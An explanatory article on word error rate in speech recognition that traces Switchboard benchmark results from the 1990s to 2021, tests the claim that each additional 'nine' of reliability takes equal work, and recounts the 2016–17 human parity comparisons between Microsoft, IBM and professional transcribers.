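# Word error rate in speech recognition: what three decades of falling error show about each additional nine of reliability

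## How word error rate is computed and what a "nine" of accuracy means

Automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software behind voice assistants, video captions and dictation programs, turns speech into text. Researchers measure its mistakes by word error rate (WER), roughly the share of words that a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds. Laboratories were already using WER to compare systems on telephone conversations in the 1990s and still use it today, so speech recognition has one of the longest measured records of falling error in artificial intelligence. That record offers evidence on how much harder it is, in general, for a system that is right 90% of the time to reach 99%, and then 99.9%.

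A recogniser starts from a waveform, the trace of air pressure at a microphone. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a common design. Every hundredth of a second, the software measures how much energy the sound has at different pitches. A neural network, trained on many hours of speech paired with transcripts, turns those measurements into a more compact form, and a second network generates the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the sound and the text so far. Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of speech. The textbook gives roughly state-of-the-art WER around 2023–24 as 1.4% for clean audiobook recordings and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

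### Scoring a transcript by hand

Scoring needs a reference transcript, a text of the recording that a person made. A program lines up the system's output with the reference, word by word, using as few edits as possible, and counts three kinds of error. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is an extra word. With N for the number of words in the reference,

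WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "please send the signed form to the clinic before noon" and the software writes "please send the signed forms to clinic before noon today".

| Reference | please | send | the | signed | form | to | the | clinic | before | noon | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | please | send | the | signed | forms | to | – | clinic | before | noon | today |
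| Error | | | | | S | | D | | | | I |

There is one error of each kind against ten reference words, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Comparing the two texts position by position would find five errors, because everything after the missing "the" has shifted by one place. The standard scoring program, sclite, from the US standards institute NIST, avoids this by giving each insertion or deletion a penalty of 3 and each substitution a penalty of 4, then searching for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. These penalties are used only to choose the alignment. Every error counts as one in the final tally, so a dropped "the" adds as much to the WER as a wrong surname.

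People often use "accuracy" to mean 100% minus WER, which is slightly off. In the example above, the recognizer got eight of the ten reference words right, so sclite would report 80% of words correct, but 100% minus WER gives 70% because WER also counts the insertion.

Insertions can also push WER above 100%. If a speaker says "yes" and the system writes "yes I think so", there are three errors against one reference word, a WER of 300%. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), some Kikuyu recordings scored above 100%, often because the model had repeated itself. The raw output in *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) also scored above 100%. No reference word matched, so substitutions and deletions alone brought WER to 100%, and a few insertions pushed it higher. Cleaning up the text lowered WER to 97.9%, though the character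 error rate was only 51%, because WER counts a word as wrong even if only one letter is wrong.

### What text normalisation does

"Mr Jones" and "Mister Jones" are the same speech, so before scoring, evaluators run the reference transcript and the system's output through a normaliser, a program that rewrites them in one standard form. It typically lowercases all text and strips punctuation. For English, Jurafsky and Martin add rules that remove "uh" and "um", match "I'm" with "I am", put numbers into one format and unify British and American spelling. NIST's format also lets a reference transcript list alternatives, so a system can write either "what are" or "what're" without penalty.

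At low error rates, these rules can move a score as much as real progress does. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) examines the widely used normaliser that OpenAI released with its Whisper speech model. In one example, the reference is "It's twelve twenty-five" and the output is "It's 12:25". The normaliser turns the first into "it is 1225" and the second into "it is 12 25", which counts as two errors against a three-word reference. A correctly transcribed list of numbers (thousand, million, two, thousand, two) had a word error rate of 500%.

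The effect on whole test sets is smaller than in those hand-picked examples, but more troubling. For a set of Polish parliamentary speeches, Kacprzak and Fraś compared a transcript with the numbers spelled out and the same transcript with digits. The two differed by about 2.2% WER, though the spoken words were the same, and a number normaliser written for Polish eliminated the difference. Number format can also reverse a ranking. When they prompted Whisper to spell out numbers in English speeches, its WER was 8.4%, against 7.9% for the unprompted model, with numbers normalised in both the output and the reference. Without normalisation, the prompted model scored marginally better against a spelled-out reference.

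The English speeches come with two versions of each transcript. Even after number normalisation, the versions disagreed on 0.31% of words, mostly over differences such as "well being" and "wellbeing". A flawless recogniser that followed the conventions of one version would still have a word error rate of about 0.3% against the other.

Normalisation also hides errors in punctuation and capitals, which matter to someone dictating a message. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company heylemon.ai, tested eleven dictation systems, two of them in an extra setting, on English messages that one speaker read aloud in a quiet room. WER ranged from 3.9% to 13.6%. Counting wrong capitals and punctuation as errors raised the range to 8.8% to 22.8%. The lower range describes how well the software recognises words, and the higher is closer to how much correcting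 the user has to do.

### Counting in nines

Engineers often describe reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate. For rates in between, the number of nines is the base-10 logarithm of 1/WER. A WER of 5.1% is log₁₀(1/0.051), or 1.29 nines.

| WER | Nines | Errors in 1,000 words | Flawless 20-word sentences, if errors were independent |
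|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.85 | 140 | 5% |
| 5.1% | 1.29 | 51 | 35% |
| 1.7% | 1.77 | 17 | 71% |
| 1% | 2.00 | 10 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 3.00 | 1 | 98% |

A thousand words is about five minutes of talk at the pace of Switchboard, a collection of US telephone conversations with about 3 million words in 240 hours.

Nines measure the ratio between error rates. Going from 14% to 5.1% removes 89 errors per thousand words, while going from 5.1% to 1.7% removes only 34. The two steps are nearly the same size in nines (0.44 and 0.48) because each cuts the error rate to roughly a third of what it was. Halving the error rate adds 0.30 of a nine, so a full nine takes about 3.3 halvings. If a test's best error rate halves every three years, each nine takes about ten years.

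A reader who must fix every mistake by hand saves less effort with each additional nine. For a reader who wants to stop checking the transcript, what matters is how rare errors have become, and nines seem the better unit for measuring that.

### From words to sentences

People generally use transcripts in whole sentences or longer passages, so the chance that a sentence contains no errors matters too. If each word independently had the same probability p of being wrong, a sentence of n words would be error-free with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 20-word sentence would then be error-free 36% of the time at 5% WER, 82% at 1%, and 98% at 0.1%.

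For small error rates, the chance of at least one error in a sentence of n words is about n times p, where p is the error rate per word. A 20-word sentence therefore has about log₁₀ 20, or 1.3, fewer nines of accuracy than its individual words, and each nine added to word accuracy adds about one nine to sentence accuracy. If errors are independent, a system needs a WER of about 0.5%, or 2.3 nines per word, to get 90% of 20-word messages completely right.

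In practice, errors on one word are "extremely dependent" on errors in its neighbours, as Jurafsky and Martin warn. One reason may be that a system that chooses each word partly from what it has already written can carry a mistake forward. In Jurafsky and Martin's sample from CallHome, a set of calls between friends and family, the system transcribed "I um the phone is" as "i got it to the fullest" and made ten errors in the whole 13-word utterance.

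Errors also cluster by speaker and recording. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) compared the error rates of a recogniser and of human transcribers for each speaker in two sets of telephone calls. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.73, so speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe tended to be hard for people too, because of something about the voice, the topic or the line.

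*Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) shows how much errors can cluster. One model had a WER of 20.3% on a sample of 100 utterances averaging 8.7 words. If errors were independent, about 14 of the utterances would have been error-free, but 53 were. A second model, with a WER of 24.4% on a different sample, had 34 error-free utterances, compared with about 11 expected if errors were independent. These are small samples of a single language at high error rates, so the exact ratio should not be applied to a system with a 2% WER, but some clustering would be expected anywhere.

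At a given WER, then, users see more perfect sentences than the simple formula predicts, and the imperfect ones are worse. Mansoor and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictation of eleven similar sentences, where a WER of 9% could mean either that one word in every eleven is wrong or that ten sentences are perfect and one is missing. A reader would probably notice the scattered errors but might miss the omission, since the transcript shows no sign of it.

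Clustering also means that the next nine has to come mostly from the speech with the highest error rate. If a service has a WER of 0.5% on nine-tenths of its speech and 15% on the remaining tenth, perhaps because of strong accents or bad phone lines, its average is just under 2%. Eliminating every error in the easy nine-tenths would only lower the average to 1.5%. Reaching 1% without improving the easy speech would require cutting the WER on the hard tenth from 15% to 5.5%, and the methods that worked on the easy speech may not help there.

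The later nines are also harder to measure because fewer errors remain to count. A test of 20,000 words contains 1,000 errors at 5% WER but only 20 at 0.1%. If those 20 come from two or three bad recordings, the score depends on whether the test includes those recordings.

### The claim that every nine costs the same

The best-known statement about how much work each nine takes comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy called it a "march of nines" and said, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." By his account, a demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and the second, third, fourth and fifth are still to come.

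Karpathy's evidence is his own experience, which he admitted is rough. In about five years at Tesla, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", or roughly 20 to 30 months per nine. Two or three nines are too few to show whether the effort per nine was constant or rising. He also said that the long gap between demo and product appears where failure has serious consequences, which is not the case for many tasks. Patel objected that much of the time in self-driving went on basic perception, which newer AI models supply from the start. Karpathy partly agreed but doubted how much they provide without further work.

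Speech recognition provides a much longer series for testing the claim, but WER counts errors per word, while Karpathy's nines count whole tasks that succeed. A system with one nine of accuracy per word (90%) therefore gets far fewer than 90% of messages entirely right.

The claim is also about work, not calendar time. If each nine takes a fixed amount of work, a field that doubles its effort should reach each one in half the time, so equal years per nine would confirm equal work only if effort had stayed level. In speech recognition, effort clearly grew. Switchboard's 240 hours of audio made a substantial corpus in the early 1990s, whereas OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours. Hours of audio are not the same thing as work, but if inputs grew on anything like that scale while the nines arrived at a steady pace, the later ones took more work. Published scores come with dates but seldom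 with budgets, so the speech record can directly test whether each nine took the same number of years, but can test whether each took the same work only by inference.

A system can have fewer nines in use than on a test. Karpathy recognizes this. He described a perfect ride in an early Waymo self-driving car around 2014, but more than a decade later he still considered the job unfinished. In speech recognition, the causes of this gap can lie outside the model. Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper on 16 whispered messages from their one speaker, and its WER was 10.1%, almost exactly one nine. They then added a common preprocessing step, a detector that discards audio it classifies as silence. The detector discarded much of the whispering, and the WER rose to 51.4%, or 0.3 of a nine, although the speech model was unchanged.

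## Error rates on the Switchboard telephone test since the 1990s

Researchers published scores on Switchboard from 1993 to the early 2020s. Its creators collected the calls for research on identifying speakers, and laboratories later used them for transcription. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) describes more than 2,900 conversations among about 550 people in the United States, in which strangers discussed a set topic. They spoke without a script, hesitating, restarting and correcting themselves, and the phone line weakened the lowest and highest parts of their voices. Even human transcribers found the calls hard to transcribe. Many laboratories made their own corrected transcripts, and Mississippi State University later transcribed the corpus again.

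### The evaluations

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) places Switchboard near the end of a series of tasks funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Recognisers began with a small vocabulary and a controlled grammar, then moved on to newspaper text read aloud and broadcast news. They came to telephone conversation late because it was especially difficult. NIST compared the laboratories by scoring their transcripts of the same recordings. ISIP, the speech group at Mississippi State, dates a first trial to late 1994 and a full evaluation to April 1995. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007) lists a telephone series from 1997 to 2001, and NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* dates the start of the next series to April 2002.

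Laboratories were still using the recordings from the March 2000 evaluation two decades later. NIST (2000) scored systems from five sites on 4,459 utterances containing 42,993 words, about half from Switchboard and half from CallHome. Cambridge University had the best single system, with a WER of 25.4% and at least one error in 65% of utterances.

Later papers report the two halves separately, and the Switchboard half became the standard benchmark. It has only 2.1 hours of speech from 40 people, or about 21,400 words, according to Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. A tenth of a percentage point in error rate is therefore about 21 words.

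### The best published scores

For the years up to 2002, the table below relies on ISIP's summaries and on Cambridge, which had the lowest error rate in both the 2000 and 2002 evaluations. *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, by Hain, Woodland and colleagues, describes the 2000 system. For the 2010s, Saon and colleagues at IBM and the transcription company Appen list error rates of 14%, 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8% and add their own 5.5%. They date the 14% only to "just a few years ago". VentureBeat's *Samsung and IBM show how Watson has improved conversational speech recognition* dates IBM's 8% to 2015.

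*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues) reports a word error rate of 5.1% and describes a plateau in the mid-2000s. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reports 4.3% for IBM.

| Date | Switchboard WER | Nines | CallHome WER | Source | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | about 78% | 0.11 | – | Hain and colleagues | Switchboard calls, with little training data |
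| April 1995 | 43% | 0.37 | – | ISIP | First full evaluation |
| Autumn 1997 | 35.1% | 0.45 | 53.7% | ISIP | Switchboard-2, a later collection |
| March 2000 | 19.3% | 0.71 | 31.4% | Hain and colleagues | The 2000 test, when new |
| April 2002 | 16.4% | 0.79 | – | Hain and colleagues | The 2000 test, now development data |
| Mid-2000s | around 15% | 0.82 | – | Xiong and colleagues | Switchboard |
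| A few years before 2017 | 14% | 0.85 | – | Saon and colleagues | Switchboard |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 1.10 | – | Saon and colleagues | The 2000 test |
| 2016 | 6.6% | 1.18 | – | Saon and colleagues | The 2000 test |
| October 2016 | 5.8% | 1.24 | 11.0% | Xiong and colleagues | The 2000 test |
| March 2017 | 5.5% | 1.26 | 10.3% | Saon and colleagues | The 2000 test |
| August 2017 | 5.1% | 1.29 | 9.8% | Xiong and colleagues | The 2000 test |
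| May 2021 | 4.3% | 1.37 | 6.8% | Tüske and colleagues | The 2000 test |

The WER was 43% in 1995 and 4.3% in 2021, a tenfold difference that suggests one nine took 26 years. However, the two rates come from different recordings, which matters a good deal in the 1990s.

Cambridge tested its 2000 system on recordings from both the 1998 and 2000 evaluations. WER was 35.0% on the 1998 set and 25.4% on the 2000 set. On the Switchboard portions alone, the gap was wider, 32.5% against 19.3%. Hain and colleagues suggested that the newer Switchboard calls had fewer hesitations and cleaner sound overall. Most of the apparent progress between the 1997 and 2000 rows therefore probably comes from easier calls.

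The test recordings have stayed the same since 2000, and the people building the systems have become familiar with them. Cambridge used them as development data in 2002, and Tüske and colleagues tuned their decoder's settings on them. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, which lets a neural network learn their voices. This reuse and overlap make the later scores look better than they would on a fresh test, though it is hard to tell by how much. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues still listed 4.3% as the best published result. They found that the same output scored 2.3% after they corrected the reference transcript and relaxed the scoring rules.

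### Statistical models and more data

Recognisers of the 1990s modelled each speech sound as a chain of a few states, called a hidden Markov model. For every hundredth of a second, a set of bell curves estimated how likely each state was to produce the recorded sound. An n-gram language model, essentially a large table of short word sequences, estimated how likely a word was to follow the two or three words before it. Engineers fitted these models to transcribed speech.

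In the 1995 evaluation, adapting the model to each speaker cut the best system's WER from 50% to 43%. Linguistic methods brought smaller gains. At a 1996 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, one team modelled how pronunciation varies in casual speech and cut WER from 46.4% to 45.3%. Another used grammatical structure to predict words and cut it from 46.2% to 45.4%. The workshop's largest gain, from 64.9% to 59%, came from a team that changed how the software analysed sound, but that team started from a much weaker system.

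Cambridge's 2000 system transcribed the Switchboard calls in stages, which show where the improvements of that period came from. The first pass, using the 1998 recipe, had a WER of 31.7%. The second reached 25.5% by correcting for the length of each speaker's vocal tract, using a larger vocabulary, looking at longer word sequences, and using models trained to separate the right transcript from plausible wrong ones. Adapting to each speaker and using a smoother language model cut the rate to 22.9%. Further adaptation and better pronunciation estimates brought it to 20.9%, models that took account of more neighbouring sounds to 20.3%, and a combination of four outputs to 19.3%. Each stage after the second pass removed between 3% and 10% of the remaining errors.

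Adding data alone was already producing smaller gains. Hain and colleagues report that trebling the training speech from 20 hours improved WER by more than 4%, while trebling it again improved WER by only 1.6%. If each further trebling had brought 40% of the previous gain, unlimited data would have improved WER by about one more point. This estimate deserves little weight, because the test included CallHome speech and the smallest training set did not, which exaggerates the first gain.

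More data and better training continued to lower the error rate. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* describes a system trained on 2,100 hours of speech, about ten times as much as before, with better methods of discriminative training. Its WER on the recordings from the 2003 evaluation was 16.1%, against 20.4% for the best system of the year before. That is an improvement of a tenth of a nine in one year, three times Cambridge's pace between 2000 and 2002. The lowest WER then hardly changed for years.

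### Neural networks

Error rates began falling again when researchers replaced the bell curves. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, kept the chain of states but used a neural network with many layers to estimate how well each state matched the sound. On calls from the 2003 evaluation, WER fell by a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%.

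Their 18.5% came from a simple recogniser that went through the audio once and did not adapt to the speaker. IBM's elaborate system had already reached 16.1% on a wider selection of calls from the same evaluation. But a single change had removed a third of the errors, a far larger gain than any in the previous decade, and most of those had come from several changes combined.

Networks with other structures then did better than the plain layered kind. A recurrent network carries information forward from one moment to the next, so it can use a long stretch of speech to interpret a sound. A convolutional network detects the same local patterns wherever they occur in time or pitch. In a 2016 baseline comparison by Xiong and colleagues, a plain network had a WER of 13.4% on the Switchboard calls, two convolutional designs had 11.1% and 10.4%, and a recurrent one had 10.3%. After the researchers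 gave the networks a summary of each speaker's voice and trained them on whole sequences, the convolutional and recurrent designs all had WERs between 8.5% and 8.9%.

Most of IBM's improvements over its previous recurrent model were small. Going from four layers to six lowered WER from 8.0% to 7.7%, and training the network to ignore who was speaking lowered it by about another tenth of a point. Saon and colleagues found the largest gain almost by accident, when they were testing a more complicated training method and noticed that it used a different description of the sound. Giving the ordinary model both descriptions lowered WER to 7.2%, which was as good as the more complicated method's result.

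Neural language models brought the next large drop in errors. An n-gram model uses only the last few words, whereas a recurrent language model can use everything earlier in the sentence. Microsoft's 2017 system also included a version that used the whole conversation so far, which lowered perplexity (roughly the number of words that remain plausible at each point) by more than 20%. Together, the neural language models removed about 24% of the errors on Switchboard and 17% on CallHome.

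The amount of training speech barely changed over this period. IBM trained its 2017 models on 262 hours of Switchboard, 1,698 hours of Fisher (a later collection of similar calls) and 15 hours of CallHome. The total is slightly less than the 2,100 hours IBM used for its DARPA programme system more than a decade earlier. Microsoft also used about 2,000 hours, as did Tüske and colleagues.

Two systems trained on small amounts of speech give an even cleaner comparison. Cambridge trained its 2002 system on 282 hours and got an error rate of 16.4%. Tüske and colleagues at IBM trained on 300 hours and got 5.0%, which is half a nine better. Cambridge had far less computing power, and the IBM researchers also trained their language models on transcripts of the Fisher calls, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of neural networks. It does rule out a shortage of recorded speech as the main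 reason for the plateau.

By 2021, the hidden Markov model was no longer needed either. Tüske and colleagues used networks that convert sound directly into text, a type Jurafsky and Martin describe. One of these networks, without a separate language model, had a WER of 4.7%, lower than that of Microsoft's full 2017 system.

### Combining many systems

All the records since 2000 in the table come from combinations of several recognisers. Two systems with the same error rate often make different mistakes. A combination program lines up their candidate words, adds up the probabilities the systems give each word, and keeps the word with the highest total. The benefit depends on differences between the systems, so researchers build variety into them.

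For Microsoft's 2017 system, the team trained 16 acoustic models, one for each pairing of four kinds of network with four inventories of speech sounds. They combined these models into eight systems, and then combined the eight. The gains for one of the inventories were as follows.

| Step in Microsoft's 2017 system | Switchboard WER |
|---|---|
| One recurrent network with an n-gram language model | 8.3% |
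| The same network with neural language models | 6.4% |
| Four kinds of network with neural language models | 5.4% |
| All eight systems together | 5.2% |
| Final rescoring | 5.1% |

Combining all the acoustic models instead of using one cut the error rate by a fifth, from 6.4% to 5.1%, or about 0.1 of a nine. This drop is larger than the gap between the records of October 2016 and August 2017, so a laboratory could have taken the record between those dates just by combining more models.

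One drawback of using this method in a product is the amount of computing it requires. Cambridge's 2002 system combined six outputs and ran about 320 times slower than real time on the servers of the day, so a five-minute call took roughly 27 hours to transcribe. Its WER on the 2002 evaluation was 23.9%. When the organisers limited processing to ten times real time, Cambridge's WER was 27.2%. The researchers wrote that minutes of processing for each second of speech were not feasible in practice.

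Faster hardware has mostly solved this problem. The four-model combination of Tüske and colleagues transcribed speech in 0.4 of its duration on one graphics processor. One of their smaller single models took about an eighth of the duration on one core of an ordinary processor.

Delay is harder to remove. Microsoft's system included language models that ran backwards from the end of each utterance, and it rescored lists of candidate sentences after a first pass. Someone uploading a recording may not mind the wait, but live captions and voice assistants cannot wait for the end of a sentence before showing its first word. Even so, Faria and colleagues cite a research system that reaches a 5.0% error rate on Switchboard with little delay, so the accuracy lost by producing text quickly has become fairly small in the laboratory.

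The gain from combining networks has also shrunk. In 2021, the best single network with external language models reached 4.5%, and combining four networks reached 4.3%. Between 2017 and 2021, the error rate of the best single acoustic model with neural language models fell 29%, from 6.3% to 4.5%, while the record fell 16%. The single-model figure is probably the better guide to what to expect from a product.

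Commercial services still made many more errors than IBM's research system. In early 2022, Faria and colleagues, whose company Mod9 sells speech recognition software, sent the Switchboard calls to four large providers. Using NIST's reference transcript and a later version of its word-mapping rules, they measured error rates of 7.95% for Microsoft, 8.05% for Amazon, 10.86% for Google and 12.20% for IBM's Watson. IBM's research system scored 4.39% under the same rules. The two lowest commercial error rates were close to the research record in 2015.

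Some of that gap comes from the test. Faria and colleagues used an older Watson model because they needed one of its features, although IBM offered a more accurate model. Google's service leaves out words like "uh-huh", and the scoring rules count each omission as an error. Research systems also receive the exact start and end of every utterance, while the services had to find the speech in a five-minute file. When Faria and colleagues gave three of the services these start and end times, WER fell by 10% to 21% under their own corrected scoring. The commercial systems also have to handle every kind of speech, while the laboratories built theirs for these calls.

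### How long each halving took

The error rate fell from 14% to 5.1% in successive cuts of 6.0, 1.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points, which removed 43%, 18%, 12%, 5% and 7% of the remaining errors. Progress seems to level off, but these figures leave out the time between results. The table below includes it, using mid-2012 as a guess for the date of the 14% result.

| Period | WER | Halving time | Nines per year |
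|---|---|---|---|
| April 1995 to March 2000 (different recordings) | 43% to 19.3% | 4 years | 0.07 |
| September 1998 to March 2000 (Cambridge, 1998 recordings) | 39.5% to 35.0% | 9 years | 0.03 |
| March 2000 to April 2002 | 19.3% to 16.4% | 9 years | 0.03 |
| April 2002 to mid-2012 | 16.4% to 14% | about 45 years | 0.01 |
| Mid-2012 to August 2017 | 14% to 5.1% | 3.5 years | 0.09 |
| August 2017 to May 2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 15 years | 0.02 |
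| March 2000 to May 2021 | 19.3% to 4.3% | 10 years | 0.03 |

The halving time for the neural network years becomes about five years if the 14% dates from 2010, or about three if it dates from 2013. The halving time for the plateau stays above 35 years in either case. The first two rows cover overlapping years, so comparing them shows how much the change of recordings mattered. On fixed recordings, Cambridge's error rate fell less than half as fast as the headline scores imply.

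Over the long run, the results fit the idea that each nine takes the same time surprisingly well. Between 2000 and 2021, the error rate halved about every 9.8 years on the Switchboard calls and about every 9.6 years on the CallHome calls, where it started at 31.4%. On the 2002 evaluation, which researchers used much less for tuning, the error rate fell from Cambridge's 23.9% to IBM's 6.3% in 2021, halving every 9.9 years. At that pace, each nine takes about 33 years.

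The agreement among the three figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all compare a Cambridge system with an IBM one, which makes them one comparison on three sets of calls. They do suggest that the Switchboard result was not a fluke. But the speed of improvement varied more than tenfold between periods within those two decades, so the ten-year figure averages very fast and very slow stretches, with no sign of a steady process underneath.

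Error rates fell by smaller steps between 2015 and 2017 mostly because Microsoft and IBM were publishing more often. From 8.0% in 2015 to 5.8% in October 2016, the gain was roughly 0.1 of a nine per year. The next two records each came five months after the one before, with gains of about 0.06 and then 0.08 of a nine per year. These rates are too noisy to show a slowdown, since the step from 5.8% to 5.5% was about 64 words on the whole test. IBM (2017) announced its 5.5% as a 20% improvement over its own 6.9% from the previous year, but it was a 5% improvement over Microsoft's result from five months earlier.

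After August 2017, the pace of improvement dropped to a quarter of what it had been, at least on the Switchboard calls, even though training had become much faster. In 2017, IBM needed about a day for one pass through the training speech on one graphics processor. By 2021, 24 newer processors could do a pass in about 20 minutes. If Karpathy's claim that each nine takes equal work meant equal computing, the years after 2017 would be evidence against it.

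On CallHome, however, the error rate fell from 9.8% to 6.8% between 2017 and 2021, a cut of 31% and about twice the pace on Switchboard. Recognisers were evidently still improving, so Switchboard scores may have had little room left to fall. Saon and colleagues had found that professional transcribers also have an error rate of about 5% on the Switchboard calls, and Tüske and colleagues described their own result as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark".

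The record best fits a pattern of plateaus that new methods break. WER stayed at around 15% for years, even though 2,000 hours of speech were already available, and fell quickly once neural networks replaced the older acoustic and language models. But changes in effort may explain part of this pattern. The plateau began at about the time the yearly NIST telephone evaluations ended, and Saon and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had used the test sets from 2002 to 2004 in more than a decade. Few laboratories may have been trying during some of the plateau. Likewise, the rapid progress from 2015 to 2017 came during a race between two large companies, and fewer groups work on a test once people believe it is solved.

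These readings lead to very different forecasts. Someone in 2012 who extrapolated the previous decade's plateau would have expected an error rate of 8% in about 2048, but it came in 2015. Someone in August 2017 who extrapolated the previous five years' burst of progress would have expected about 2.4% by May 2021, when the record was 4.3%.

Extrapolation is no more useful for predicting when WER will reach 1%, the second nine. Starting from 4.3% in 2021, WER would reach 1% around 2042 at the average pace since 2000, around 2028 at the pace of the neural network years, and around 2053 at the pace after 2017. Even if a system reached 1%, the official reference transcript has too many errors to show it. Correcting only the transcript lowered IBM's score from 4.39% to 2.72%.

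## The human parity experiments of 2016 and 2017

Two people who carefully transcribe the same call will disagree in places. Researchers score one person's transcript against a reference transcript to get a human word error rate, which they use as a benchmark for machines. In October 2016, a Microsoft team announced that its recogniser had matched professional transcribers on the Switchboard and CallHome tests, and called this human parity. IBM disputed the claim five months later. The two companies' systems had word error rates less than a percentage point apart, so the dispute was mostly about how accurately people transcribe.

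### Listeners and machines in the 1990s

Until then, the usual source for human accuracy was a survey from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997). Lippmann collected tests in which people and recognisers had transcribed the same or similar speech, and took the lowest error rates he could find for people and for recognisers.

| Speech | Listeners | Best machine | Gap in nines |
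|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (errors per string) | 0.009% | 0.72% | 1.9 |
| Queries to a naval database | 0.1% | 3.6% | 1.6 |
| Business news, close microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% | 1.2 |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | 24% | 1.5 |
| Business news with loud car noise | 1% | 12.8% | 1.1 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Switchboard calls | 4% | 43% | 1.0 |

People made between 10 and 80 times fewer errors than machines on every task except recognizing letters. The letter comparison was unfair to people because they heard the letters run together, while the machine received them one at a time.

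The human figures are less precise than they look. The figure for naval queries comes from one listener, who missed three of 2,561 words. The first two business news figures are majority votes among three listeners. Across all the microphones in that test, individual listeners averaged a WER of 1.9% and the three-listener committees 0.5%. Lippmann also pointed out that his survey made the machines look better than they were, because each row uses the recogniser that did best on that kind of speech, and no single system could have matched all the scores.

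The 4% figure for Switchboard has the weakest source, a personal communication that Lippmann cites without published data. Court reporters and temporary staff had typed the original transcripts. Linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 words by listening repeatedly to both sides of each call, examining the waveform and voting on difficult passages. The original transcripts differed from the checked ones on 4% of words, and researchers quoted that figure for nearly twenty years.

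He also reported an experiment that helps explain why machines were so far behind on telephone calls. Volunteers held spontaneous conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. A recogniser had a WER of 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings. Because the words were the same, nearly half the errors on the conversations came from the way people talk spontaneously.

### Microsoft's blind test

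The Microsoft team wanted to replace the 4% figure with a measurement on the test recordings themselves. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of audio each week to a large commercial transcription vendor, where one person typed each recording from scratch and a second listened to it and corrected the text. One week, Xiong and colleagues added the recordings from the 2000 test set to the batch without telling the vendor which ones they were.

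The transcribers received the same short segments as the recogniser, each a sentence or fragment from one side of a call. The two speakers were clearly separated, which made the work easier, but not hearing what the other person had just said made it harder.

The researchers then rewrote the human transcripts to remove differences in convention and scored them with NIST's rules. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, team members Andreas Stolcke and Jasha Droppo wrote that they had developed the rewriting rules partly by trial and error against the reference, and conceded that this was effectively "cheating" in the transcribers' favour.

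The transcribers had a WER of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and the recogniser had 5.8% and 11.0%. The differences were about 21 words on Switchboard and 65 on CallHome. Xiong and colleagues wrote that their system "edges past the human benchmark", but neither difference was statistically significant. The results support only the claim that no difference in average error was detectable between this system and this vendor's transcribers on these recordings.

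The blind design avoided the extra care that transcribers may take when they know researchers are measuring them. The figure therefore reflects ordinary paid work, which is what a business choosing between people and software would want to know. It does not show how well people can transcribe when they try hard.

In Lippmann's survey, people led machines on Switchboard by about one nine, and by October 2016 the lead had gone. About five-sixths of that change came from machines' error rate falling from 43% to 5.8%. The rest came from the measured human error rate rising from 4% to 5.9%, which had nothing to do with better recognisers. The split is approximate because the recordings differ.

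### IBM's replication

The 5.9% looked high to IBM's researchers, who knew of the earlier 4% figure. Saon and colleagues arranged their own test with Appen, IBM's regular transcription supplier. Three people independently transcribed all the recordings, and a fourth, more senior, checked each transcript. All were native speakers of US English with good records on earlier projects. They also studied the transcription rules of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) at the University of Pennsylvania, which the reference transcripts follow.

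The first pass took an estimated 12 to 14 hours per hour of speech, with three or four listens to the audio, and the check took about two more. The two test sets together last 3.7 hours, so each transcriber would have needed 44 to 52 hours for the first pass.

| | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, October 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
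| Appen transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Appen transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Appen transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's system, August 2017 | 5.1% | 9.8% |

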